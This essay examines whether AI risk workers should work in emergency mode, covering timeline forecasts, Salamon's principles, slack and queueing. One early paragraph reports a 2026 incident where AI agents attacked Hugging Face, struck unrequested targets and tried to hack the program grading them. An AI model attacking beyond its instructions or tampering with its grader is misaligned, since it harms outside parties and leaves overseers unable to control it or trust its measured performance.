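# Emergency Mode and Strategic Judgement in AI Risk Work

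## What it means to treat AI risk as an emergency

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence leads to mass death or a permanent loss of human control, across a whole society or the whole species. People who worry about it mostly have two routes in mind. Someone could use a capable system to attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, or the systems themselves could pursue aims their developers never intended, competently enough that nobody manages to stop them. Researchers call the work of preventing the second outcome alignment.

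Much of the early writing about AI risk came from two overlapping communities. The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason better under uncertainty, and many of them concluded early on that AI was the most important subject to think about. Effective altruism took shape a few years later and encourages people to put their money and careers wherever they will do the most good. Its members support work on global health and farmed animals as well as on AI.

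Members of both communities now disagree about how to work. Many treat AI risk as an emergency. They expect the decisive events within a few years and think nearly everything else should take lower priority. Others, who often take the danger just as seriously, think working this way for years has worn people out and made their strategy worse.

### Urgency, importance and emergency

The word "emergency" conflates several ideas, including importance and urgency. Importance is how much is at stake, while urgency is how quickly the chance to change the outcome shrinks as people wait. An expiring parking meter, for example, is urgent but of little importance.

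A house fire is urgent and important, and other features make it sensible to drop everything. The residents can see the flames, they know what to do (get out and call the fire brigade), and the fire will be over by evening. The next day they can go back to whatever they dropped.

Someone with type 2 diabetes may lose her sight or a foot, so the illness is about as important to her as a fire would be. But the outcome depends on years of medication, diet and check-ups. A frantic week achieves very little, and it does harm if it leaves her too tired to keep up the routine.

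Then there are problems with an unknown deadline. Imagine a village below an old dam, where the inspectors cannot tell whether the wall will fail this winter or in thirty years. Every year of waiting is a gamble, so the villagers have a reason to hurry. If they all quit their jobs to stack sandbags and the dam holds for a decade, though, they will be broke and exhausted by the time anyone is ready to repair it. AI risk resembles the dam more than the fire, with the complication that people also disagree about which repairs would work. (Anna Salamon, a rationalist writer, has proposed tests for when emergency behaviour makes sense, and how well people know what would help is one of the things she asks about.)

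Emergency mode is a way of working in which people suspend normal upkeep, leisure and reflection because they believe a threat is immediate. Emergency framing is describing a problem to others as an emergency in order to move them to act. Either can occur without the other. A trauma team works in emergency mode without telling the public anything, and a campaign group can insist that a crisis is urgent while its own staff keep office hours and take holidays. People can also believe a problem is urgent without working in emergency mode. Someone may think AI development must slow down this year and still conclude that they can contribute most by thinking carefully through one proposal and getting enough sleep while they write it.

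### Why the feeling is strong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes a "swarm" of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

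The incident changed how some people felt about arguments they had known for years. One of them, who works at an organisation focused on AI safety, described the change in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2022 they had read Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe and found it intellectually convincing, but it "didn't feel that real". Later they drifted towards a more moderate view, put the chance of doom at 5 to 15 per cent "in a kind of emotional vibes way", and scoffed at the idea that an AI might break out in the middle of a laboratory test. After the swarm they came to see serious loss of control as the default path unless society responds. They also began to take seriously the possibility that society has only six months to two years to react, rather than the five or ten years they had counted on. They report being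 scared, but also "clearer, crisper, more confident" that their work is worthwhile.

This is one person's story, and the writer admits to reasoning largely from the gut. It shows how someone can suddenly come to see a situation as an emergency, long after encountering the arguments for it. It also shows two separate judgements changing together. The incident is good evidence of how badly current agents can behave under pressure to succeed, but rather weaker evidence about timelines.

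Evidence about dates came in the autumn from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation of how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. One reader who replied to the post said this report had been their turning point. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, though that number rests on informal polls and interviews.

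Outsiders can check only some of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the evidence for them on trust.

### How far the forecasts diverge

AI timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters who seem to contradict each other are often forecasting different levels.

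The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have happened) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. They noted that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in.

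METR's report upset this gradual picture within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

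The group used several methods to reach its forecast of 2027, and most of them roughly agree. Extrapolating the recent improvement in "research taste", meaning the ability to pick promising ideas, gives the second half of 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028, though the forecasters warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. Much of the evidence comes from one company, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The forecasters also could not determine why their earlier model had been so wrong, so the new forecast could also be badly wrong, in either direction.

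Others drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also relays a much more alarming view from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer.

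In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the short forecasts rest on the wrong data. He uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how long a research task AI can handle in daily work, and finds that these tasks are much shorter than the benchmarks imply and that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's measurements would predict. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published equally detailed figures. So the strongest evidence for 2027 and some of the best evidence against it come from different companies, and neither side has yet had to explain the other's data.

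The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much longer forecast. The institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, if it happens, the median date at 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median date of 2047.

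The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so AGI becomes more likely than not somewhat after 2050. (This is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions.) This forecast is at the slow end of the range, but a one-in-five chance of something this large within thirteen years would still strike most people as alarming.

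Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since a machine could take over AI research years before it outperforms good lawyers and accountants at an acceptable price. But definitions cannot explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires about as much ability as the institute's definition of AGI, and the group puts the chance of reaching that milestone before 2028 at up to 65%.

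The institute's survey is also the older evidence. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before the Hugging Face incident and METR's report. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one Anthropic model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. These results are a reason to lean earlier than 2050, but they don't show how much earlier, and people who forecast benchmarks well over short periods may not be good at forecasting when AI will transform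 an economy.

People who agree that time is short disagree about how much more to ask for. In September Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that the industry should slow down but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

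### The critics' argument

The new forecasts have affected how people work. Lifland and colleagues opened their November post by explaining that they wanted to publish it quickly because the topic was urgent. They said the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. Mowshowitz called the question of why progress is accelerating "a huge deal" but postponed a closer look because travel and a new model release had left him severely short of time. Critics worry about a field that always works this way, not about occasional rushed weeks, which journalists and accountants also have.

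They need not think that the danger is small or the forecasts wrong. Their complaint is about what a standing emergency does to the people trying to prevent a catastrophe, and in particular to their slack, meaning the spare time, money, energy or attention that no current demand has claimed. Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. People who work on AI risk do much of that work in emergency mode.
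2. Emergency mode removes their slack.
3. People who lose their slack attend to fewer things, mostly whatever is nearest and most pressing.
4. Narrower attention leads them to worse strategy: they choose worse projects, and they are slower to notice when a project has stopped making sense or has begun to do harm.
5. In this field, better strategy is worth more than the speed that emergency mode gains.

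People with short timelines object most strongly to the fifth premise, because a better plan is no use if it comes too late. If all five premises hold, people who work on AI risk should protect some of their slack even when they believe time is short, and accept that some work will go more slowly.

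## When emergency behaviour makes sense

By 2022, various people had told Anna Salamon that they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she tried to work out which changes make sense in which kinds of emergency. Salamon had worked on AI risk for more than a decade and thought AI might well kill everyone. She warned readers that the post mixed straightforward reasoning with personal opinions she would find hard to justify.

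### Time-scale and map quality

People can get more done on one task for a while by skipping meals, sleep and exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends. Salamon describes this as borrowing from the future, and her first principle is that it matters how long the emergency lasts. Staying up may make sense for someone with five hours to finish a job, but someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping tonight, because being tired would slow their work over the following days. Different resources run out at different speeds. Most people can skip exercise for a fortnight without much harm, but they can't go that long without sleep.

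Her second principle concerns map quality, meaning how well people know which actions would solve the problem. When nothing is pressing, many people read odd books, pick up crafts, make friends and fix up their homes. Salamon thinks this makes them more capable in general, and that in an emergency it can be worth giving up some of that capability for progress on the one thing that matters. Her example is a homeowner who knows she will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage. It may be sensible for her to work far too many hours at a tedious job, even if it dulls her mind, because she knows exactly what the extra work will achieve.

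Now suppose she learns that she may lose the house but can't find out why. The cause could be a disputed title, subsidence or a planned road. Extra shifts might not help, and she would do better to stay alert, read the documents properly and keep in touch with her friend who is a surveyor. Salamon claims more generally that when people don't know what will help, their all-round abilities are more likely to be useful than whatever they would have gained by giving them up.

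She based her conclusion more on her view that AI risk is a poorly understood problem than on any view about dates. She wouldn't have been surprised if the period of highest risk was two years away, or more than thirty. But she thought that most of the people burning themselves out on one path might contribute at least as much by building general abilities, even over five years. In the comments she added that even if AI arrived in five years, giving up hobbies and deep interests would probably not help in most cases. The commenter she was answering agreed that people were sprinting when they should pace themselves, and compared the situation to a marathon of unknown length.

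Her conclusion can hold even with a shorter deadline, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose two researchers start on the same plan, which has a probability *p* of being sound and is otherwise worthless. One works 60 hours a week and never reconsiders. The other works 35 hours and, if the plan is worthless, discovers this by the end of the first year and moves to one that works. Over *T* years, the first can expect to do 60*pT* units of useful work, and the second 35*pT* + 35(1 − *p*)(*T* − 1). With ten years available, the first does more only if *p* is above about 56%. The threshold is 53% with five years and 41% with two. Confidence in the plan therefore matters much more than whether there are ten years left or five. If only one year is left, the first researcher can expect to do more useful work because nobody has time to switch.

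These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the person working 35 hours notices the dead end and the person working 60 doesn't. If both noticed, the person working 60 hours would always get more done, as long as they could keep it up. Salamon's argument requires that overworked people notice less. She believes this from experience, but the post contains little evidence for it.

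### Four kinds of emergency

Emergency behaviour most clearly makes sense when the deadline is short and people know what needs doing. A homeowner with a mortgage payment due on Friday should take extra shifts and let the laundry pile up. Salamon accepts emergency mode in such cases, and conceded this to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had defended 60-hour weeks in the comments. If only one engineering project could affect AI safety, and each person's contribution mattered for only a year or two, she would expect obsessive 60-hour weeks to produce more than 35-hour ones. She once extended this to "probably even five years", though she would still want holidays and days off, because without them she would expect many people to work hard at dumb subtasks.

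When the deadline is distant and people know what needs to be done, the situation is more like paying off a whole mortgage. The homeowner knows what she has to pay every month for 25 years, but if she works double shifts the entire time, her health will probably fail before the payments end. She should find a pace she can keep up. She may still have to give some things up for good, such as an expensive hobby, but she shouldn't give up anything she will need in year ten.

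When the deadline is short and people have little idea what would help, the two principles conflict. The deadline makes borrowing from the future attractive, but nobody knows how to use what is borrowed. Salamon says that even here people should mostly protect their general abilities. They can still act urgently. Doctors who have a very sick patient and no diagnosis move fast, but they start with tests instead of operating at random. One commenter on the post compared the situation to a software project built on the wrong theory of the program, where roughly no amount of programming energy will help and the team has to go back and think. A short burst of overwork can be worthwhile if it goes into finding out what would help. If the deadline is too close for anyone to find out in time, people may have to gamble on their best guess. Salamon doesn't discuss that possibility in the post, though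 it is the one people with the shortest timelines worry about.

When the deadline is far off and people understand the problem poorly, both principles support a life that looks fairly normal. Salamon wanted people in this position to build abilities that would be useful in many different futures. Her list includes being able to trust each other's word, deep scientific knowledge (not all of it about AI), and practice at finishing projects of any kind, including films and buildings. It also includes time, meaning that AI and chip manufacturing are less advanced than they might have been. She still wanted people to pay attention to AI, and to do the obvious alignment experiments when they knew what those were and could do them without exhausting themselves.

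Salamon was uncertain about dates, and the range she considered possible included both of the poorly mapped cases, so she could give one answer for AI risk without settling the timelines.

### Waking up or borrowing

A fright sometimes improves people's lives. Salamon had heard of people who came close to death and then suddenly felt in touch with what mattered to them, and one friend who'd had cancer told her this directly. She suspects some people are drawn to AI risk because they hope it will do the same for them, by clearing away habits and obligations they never really chose.

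People who have had a wake-up call and people who are borrowing from the future may both say that everything changed once they understood the danger. Salamon tells them apart by their long-term abilities. After a real wake-up call, people find some courage. They make friends now instead of putting it off, face up to minor conflicts, and try research that might surprise them. They exercise and keep their homes in a condition that is good for them. People who are borrowing from the future rely on stimulants and live in unpleasant homes. They say they have no time for textbooks, and they lack the energy to take an interest in anything new.

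These signs take a while to appear. The Effective Altruism Forum writer who felt "clearer, crisper, more confident" after the attack on Hugging Face could be in either group, and the way to find out would be to look at how they were living six months later. The signs can also mislead, since a sensible person three weeks into a justified sprint may have a filthy kitchen. Another commenter noted that the community is prone to depression anyway, and asked whether these people were burning themselves out for AI or using it as an excuse to skip unpleasant chores. Salamon allowed that it might partly be an excuse. But she said a number of people had told her they got worse at serious hobbies, and at spending time with friends, after they began to worry about AI, and that the same had happened to her for years. When someone asked how many, she could easily name five who had brought it up themselves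 and guessed at about twenty more, though she admitted she might have been reading the pattern into what they said. Her account is enough reason to take the problem seriously, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Salamon later developed the idea of borrowing into what she calls a toy model, in *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"; and an upside of burnout*. In it, willpower is credit that a person's planning mind holds with the rest of the mind. People spend this credit when they make themselves do things they don't feel like doing, such as going on a string of disappointing first dates, and they earn it back with interest if one of the dates leads to a good relationship. They burn out when too many of these bets fail and the credit runs out. If that's roughly right, a poor map does harm that the 2022 post doesn't mention. People who can't tell which projects will work lose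 more of their bets, so they may burn out at a workload that others could sustain on a project that was visibly succeeding.

### Emergencies that spread by themselves

Salamon moved one section of the post to a comment because she was less sure of it. The section begins with a former housemate who answered the door to a Jehovah's Witness and tried to explain how chain letters work. A chain letter promises people good things if they send it on, so it can keep circulating whether or not the promises are true.

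She thinks claims of emergency can spread in a similar way. If a message convinces people that a threat is worth giving up their free time and annoying their friends, they will pass it on. When she looked at less filtered parts of Twitter, or asked her Lyft drivers what was going on in the world, she heard about many emergencies, most of them unrelated to AI. She suspected that people were wasting a lot of effort on emergencies that weren't real. She adds that people in a hurry make worse decisions, which con artists are said to exploit. So a weak argument may survive because frightened people forward it before checking it.

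She does not claim this shows that any particular claim of emergency is false, and people who want to know whether AI is dangerous have to look at the evidence about AI. But it does justify some extra caution. She suggests treating "this is an emergency and you must do Y" a bit more like a request for money, and insisting on an argument that makes sense to you personally, especially when the message asks you to exhaust yourself for the benefit of whoever sent it. She also points out that "X is in a bad way" is more likely to be true than "X is in a bad way, and you should burn yourself out doing A about it", because the second claim includes the first and adds to it. This seems particularly relevant to AI risk, where the evidence of danger is much better than the evidence for any single remedy.

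Reassurance can also spread for bad reasons. People like to hear that they can stop worrying, and companies with something to sell have a strong incentive to tell them so. Salamon's caution is useful only if people apply it to reassurance as well as alarm.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, wrote in a later review that the comment had substantially lowered his estimate of how many real emergencies there are. He also admitted that he finds emergencies attractive, because in a fire there is no uncertainty or awkwardness, every move is forced, and he doesn't have to take responsibility for harder trade-offs. If many people feel this way, some will treat a situation as an emergency even when nobody has pressed them to.

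### Bensinger and the pendulum

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, loved the post but had two complaints. One was that such writing tends to treat AI as separate from daily life. Parents who save for their child's education want the child to have a good future, which is also a reason to reduce the chance that AI kills the child first. Bensinger didn't see this as self-sacrifice, because it is in his own interest that he and his children not die.

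Bensinger also objected that Salamon seemed to be correcting for people who had gone too far towards work and worry, when she could have described the balance she thought was right. He thought many readers need something closer to the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do much harder things without falling apart. He was wary of writing that associates not worrying about extinction with words like "healthy" and "grounded" without arguing for the connection, since someone's best self might care more about preventing extinction than about anything else.

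Salamon agreed that there is only one world, but said that people don't always believe their own arguments at a gut level. She thought many people in the field believe they *ought* to believe that safety work helps, without really expecting it to. Around 2016 she badly wanted a child, but decided she probably shouldn't have one because she thought timelines were short and she could contribute. She examined her feelings with every technique she knew and consulted friends, most of whom thought she was fine, both then and a few years later. But after a while she fell into a "bleached out depression", in which she had trouble caring about anything and found it easier to go through the motions of trying. She warned people to be careful about pursuing their deepest goals through plans they don't believe in at a gut level. Bensinger said this moved him towards her view about having children.

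This is one person's account, given in hindsight, and other people may postpone children without any such effect. But it answers part of his complaint. If giving up a deep personal goal can damage someone's ability to care about their work, even a person who cares only about preventing extinction has a reason to be careful about such sacrifices.

As for the pendulum, Salamon said she hadn't meant her post as a rallying cry against burnout, and worried that readers had upvoted it as one. She wanted to discuss the causes one at a time. She also rejected the idea that she was looking for a balance. She thinks weighing costs against benefits makes sense in short crises that people understand reasonably well. Elsewhere, she would rather people act in ways that seem sound in themselves, and leave room for the kind of leisure that sometimes leads to unexpected ideas. She agreed that many people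 underestimate what they can do, and suspected that they are often the same people who burn out. Bensinger then conceded that his complaint was about a larger class of posts, and that hers might not be an example.

Her answer about balance leaves a practical problem, because people still have to decide on Saturday morning whether to work. If they understand their situation too poorly to weigh the pros and cons, it's hard to see how they can tell a healthy amount of leisure from too much.

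### How does an hour of Egyptology help?

Salamon had written that in 2008 she hoped the people who came to care about AI risk would be a varied crowd, making films and doing many kinds of science while watching for clues. Things had turned out less well, and she wanted to know why. A commenter called steven0461 replied that people avoid living this way because they think the costs outweigh the benefits. If she disagreed, he said, she should show them the causal pathway by which an hour spent on Egyptology, motorcycle repair or fan fiction does more good than another hour thinking about AI risk.

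Salamon doesn't seem to have answered him directly. She came closest in her reply to Shlegeris, where she argued that safety work is still confused and often subtle, and that it needs people who notice small mismatches between what they are doing and what makes sense, and who will backtrack even if they lose face. In most cases she expects more of this from people who average 35 hours a week than from people who average 60.

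This is a pathway of sorts, but it supports rest and variety better than it supports Egyptology. Its strength also depends on how much someone already works. Someone working 60 hours a week will be tired during the next hour of thinking about AI, and an hour in the garage may well be worth more. For someone working 20 hours, steven0461's comparison probably favours the work. Settling the question would require knowing how many hours people can work before their judgement gets noticeably worse, and neither of them offered data on that.

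Pace raised a related doubt about Salamon's picture of ordinary life. He said that much of what people do in their free time, such as texting and watching YouTube, makes them happy for the moment or raises their status among friends. If he's right, her second principle protects much less leisure than it first appears to, because it gives people little reason to keep activities that don't make them more capable. They may have other reasons to keep them, such as enjoyment.

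### Do better maps change the answer?

Salamon's second principle depends on people knowing little about what works, so it should weaken as they learn more. She told Shlegeris she would change her mind only if one project were most of what matters and each person's contribution mattered for only a short time. In 2022 she thought neither was true, because she didn't believe AI was within two years and saw no single project that mattered most.

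The time condition now looks different for anyone who accepts the forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They have about the year or two that Salamon had in mind, so for them her advice depends almost entirely on the quality of the map.

As concrete research programmes grow, more people know which experiment to run next in their own area and how to tell whether it worked. Someone investigating a defined question with a fixed end date, as METR did for 11 weeks at Anthropic, is in a position fairly close to the homeowner's, and a few weeks of long hours could make sense for them. But people can know how to do the next task well without knowing whether it will make AI safer. Salamon repeats a friend's joke about a gathering of prominent effective altruists. The opening question might as well have been "Which of these 30 organisations do you work for, each with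 at most a 0.1% chance of saving the world?", and then everyone talked shop. Even if those chances simply add up, they come to at most 3%, and almost nobody was discussing the other 97%. With a hundred more such organisations, people would have much better conversations about their own work, but their understanding of the overall problem might hardly improve.

Understanding of the problem improves as people find out which programmes reduce the risk, but there is still a lot of disagreement about which ones do. Amodei expects a lot from an extra year or two, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. They differ so much about the size of the job that they can't both understand the problem well.

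The principle probably weakens only for some people. An engineer building a tool that several teams have already found useful has less reason to hold back than in 2022. A funder choosing between twenty growing programmes has more to work out than before, and exhaustion would do at least as much damage. Salamon wants the people doing the work to notice problems too, which counts against having engineers work in emergency mode while a few well-rested people handle strategy.

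More recently, in her 2025 post *What's going on at CFAR?*, about the rationality-training organisation she runs, she adopted a rule against making large sacrifices without a feedback loop grounded in what people actually know and care about. Someone considering a year of 60-hour weeks on a safety project could apply a version of this rule by asking what result in the first few months would show that the project isn't working, and whether they would still be in a fit state to notice.

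## Slack and what it is for

Rationalists have used "slack" as a term of their own since 2017, when Mowshowitz defined it in a post as the "absence of binding constraints on behavior". LessWrong's *Slack* page, which collects the community's writing on the subject, still uses almost the same words. A constraint binds when it changes what someone does. If a woman has a budget of $2,000 a month and only wants to spend $1,700, the budget doesn't bind, and she can repair a broken boiler without giving anything up. If she needs all $2,000, she has to give up something else to repair it.

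One reader objected that this sounded like a synonym for freedom, which would make a new word unnecessary. He suggested that having slack means keeping some of a resource, such as time, money or goodwill, spare for when an opportunity comes up. Mowshowitz thought this wasn't a bad attempt, but hoped someone could do better.

The two definitions usually agree, because spare money keeps a budget from binding. But an office worker with an empty afternoon may be unable to use it, because her manager gives extra work to anyone who doesn't look busy. Toyota's assembly lines are closer to the reverse. The company keeps few spare parts beside the line, because it regards stockpiles as waste, but any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop production. The resource definition is easier to apply to overwork, since people can count their free hours, but it doesn't cover whether they are allowed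 to use them.

Mowshowitz didn't try to prove that slack matters, but referred readers to *Scarcity*, a book by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, for the full case. His psychological claims are therefore only as good as the evidence for theirs. He allowed that people can be right to give up their slack for a while, for example when they are about to be evicted, but wrote that most times are ordinary and call for ordinary effort. People who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will reply that these times aren't ordinary, but they still need to know what they would lose by giving up their slack.

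### Three uses of slack

Slack lets a team handle unexpected events. If a colleague falls ill in the week that an AI company releases a new model, a small safety team with a few free days can cope, but one without them has to do something badly or drop it.

Slack also stops one shortage from causing the next. Mowshowitz wrote that "Lack of Slack compounds and traps". Suppose a researcher is too busy to document her code. A month later she needs two days to work out what it does, so she submits a grant application late, and then she spends the spring looking for money when she should be doing research. With one free day to document the code, she might have avoided those months of fundraising.

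The use of slack that matters most to the critics' argument is less obvious. In *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things* (2022), Raemon describes a winter when his team at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, took on many difficult projects at once. He and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, discussed whether this had been wise. Raemon listed the usual dangers, such as exhausting the team's reserves or facing several surprises together. Wentworth said he cared more about the room slack gave people to notice subtle things and think about them.

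Raemon turned this into a rough model of how people spend their time. They do things on purpose, such as their jobs. They rest or have fun. And sometimes they notice something unrelated to either, think it over, and follow it somewhere useful. When people have too many problems to deal with, they stop this third activity first.

People who stop exploring get no signal that they have stopped. Someone who neglects their work hears from colleagues, and someone who neglects rest eventually burns out and spends a week recovering. But a person who would have had an important thought in the shower, and didn't because they were worrying about a deadline, notices nothing unusual. Raemon thinks this is especially harmful for people working on problems they don't understand how to solve, such as AI alignment. Those people most need to explore, and they can't schedule a discovery.

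The lack of warning also makes the argument hard to check. Raemon doesn't name anything his team failed to notice that winter, and if he is right, he may not be able to. A team that missed nothing would feel the same. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect. Someone could look for indirect evidence, such as whether teams change or abandon projects more often in quiet months than in busy ones.

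Doing less may not get people noticing things again, either, because people who cut back under pressure tend to drop whatever nobody will ask them about. In 2017 Raemon described an overworked conference organiser who tries to cut down. People will shout at her if the food runs out, but nobody will complain if the breaks last 10 minutes instead of 30, even though the conversations in those breaks may be the main purpose of the conference. So she protects the catering and never gets round to thinking about the breaks.

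### Slack in groups

When four people in a group of five have packed calendars, they can still arrange a meeting if the fifth can come at any time. The whole group benefits from one person keeping a clear calendar. Wentworth argues that one person's spare money, rooms and emotional energy also benefit the group, and that people will therefore keep less slack than would be best for their group.

Groups can also share slack, so they need less of it in total. Suppose nine colleagues each have weeks that typically run about four hours over or under plan, independently of one another. If each of them covers a typical overrun alone, they need 36 spare hours between them. If they cover for each other, they need only about 12, because some people's good weeks offset other people's bad ones, and the typical variation in their total hours grows with the square root of the number of people. The saving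 disappears when everyone has a bad week at once. An event like the attack on Hugging Face creates urgent work for most people in AI safety in the same few days, so they would be unwise to rely on each other's spare time.

A household in Berkeley, California, shows what may happen when a group runs short of slack. In *takeaways from one year of lockdown* (March 2021), mingyuan, a member of the city's rationalist community, described a year of extreme caution about COVID in a house that began with about ten people. During the first summer, she was afraid of her housemates going for walks in masks. She thought the strictness had made sense at first, when nobody knew much about the virus, but that her social group had since been "insanely overcautious". She still didn't know what to do about it.

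Raemon, who had been through similar negotiations in his own group house, replied that the people involved were too tired to start again. He guessed that someone would typically raise the subject, hear that the others were too exhausted to discuss it, and be unable to take it further. If even one or two housemates lacked the energy to reconsider, everyone stayed under the old rules.

Mingyuan and her readers offered several explanations besides exhaustion. People had become used to being afraid. The end always seemed to be a month or two away, so she kept asking whether she could hold out a little longer, not whether she would choose a whole year of living this way. People who took more risks might find that cautious friends refused to see them. House size probably mattered a lot too. One reader lived only with a spouse, and when the isolation became unbearable, they agreed on bicycle rides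 in a single conversation. Another found a house of about five manageable, but in a house of ten, one person's bicycle ride could require the agreement of nine others.

These explanations can all be true at once, and a big house with many vetoes also uses up more of everyone's energy, so the example can't show how much difference slack alone would have made. But it does show intelligent people who cared a lot about reasoning well keeping an emergency rule for months after they would have rejected it on reflection. In *reflections on lockdown, two years out* (2023), mingyuan answered "Absolutely not" when a reader asked whether the lockdown had been worth it.

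### What a queue can teach

Engineers can explain precisely why spare capacity helps with shocks. Suppose someone does one task at a time, and tasks arrive at random, take an hour on average, and vary a lot in length. The person's load is the share of their time they spend working. *Queues and You*, a USENIX tutorial on computer performance, explains that this equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a task takes. If eight tasks arrive every ten hours, the load is 80%.

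The tutorial also gives Little's law, which is that the average number of tasks in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Call the average wait *W*, the average task length *S*, the arrival rate *λ* and the load *ρ* = *λS*. Each task spends *W* + *S* in the system, so a new arrival finds *λ*(*W* + *S*) tasks ahead of it on average. Each of those takes *S* to clear. (In the standard model this holds even for the task in progress, because the time already spent on it gives no clue to how much is left.) So *W* = *ρ*(*W* + *S*), which rearranges to

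*W* = *S* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

For tasks of an hour each, this gives:

| Load | Average wait | Tasks finished in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 50 |
| 60% | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| 80% | 4 hours | 80 |
| 90% | 9 hours | 90 |
| 95% | 19 hours | 95 |

Raising load from 80% to 90% adds more delay than raising it from zero to 80%. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) explains that a burst of arrivals takes far longer to clear when only 10% of capacity is free than when half of it is. Psych Safety's *Queueing Theory & Slack* applies the same ratio to teams and adds that a team near capacity can go from busy to overwhelmed with little warning.

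A commenter on Mowshowitz's post made the stronger claim that all systems, including a person's mind and body, get the most done at roughly 60% of their maximum load, so people need about 40% slack. Raemon repeated the figure and later reported that he had lived at about 60% for a year and found it generally good.

The last column of the table contradicts the claim, at least for a simple queue. Completed work keeps rising with load until the person has no free time. Someone at 60% finishes a third fewer tasks than someone at 90%, but with a much shorter delay. The recommended figure also varies. When a reader asked where 60% came from, another searched and mostly found people recommending 80%. *Queuing theory* (ampdot, 2023) recommends 70% in the title of one copy of the post and 60% in the title of another. One commenter pointed out that record marathon pace is about 55% of record sprint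 pace, but a marathon runner at record pace has no slack, because he is running as fast as he can for two hours.

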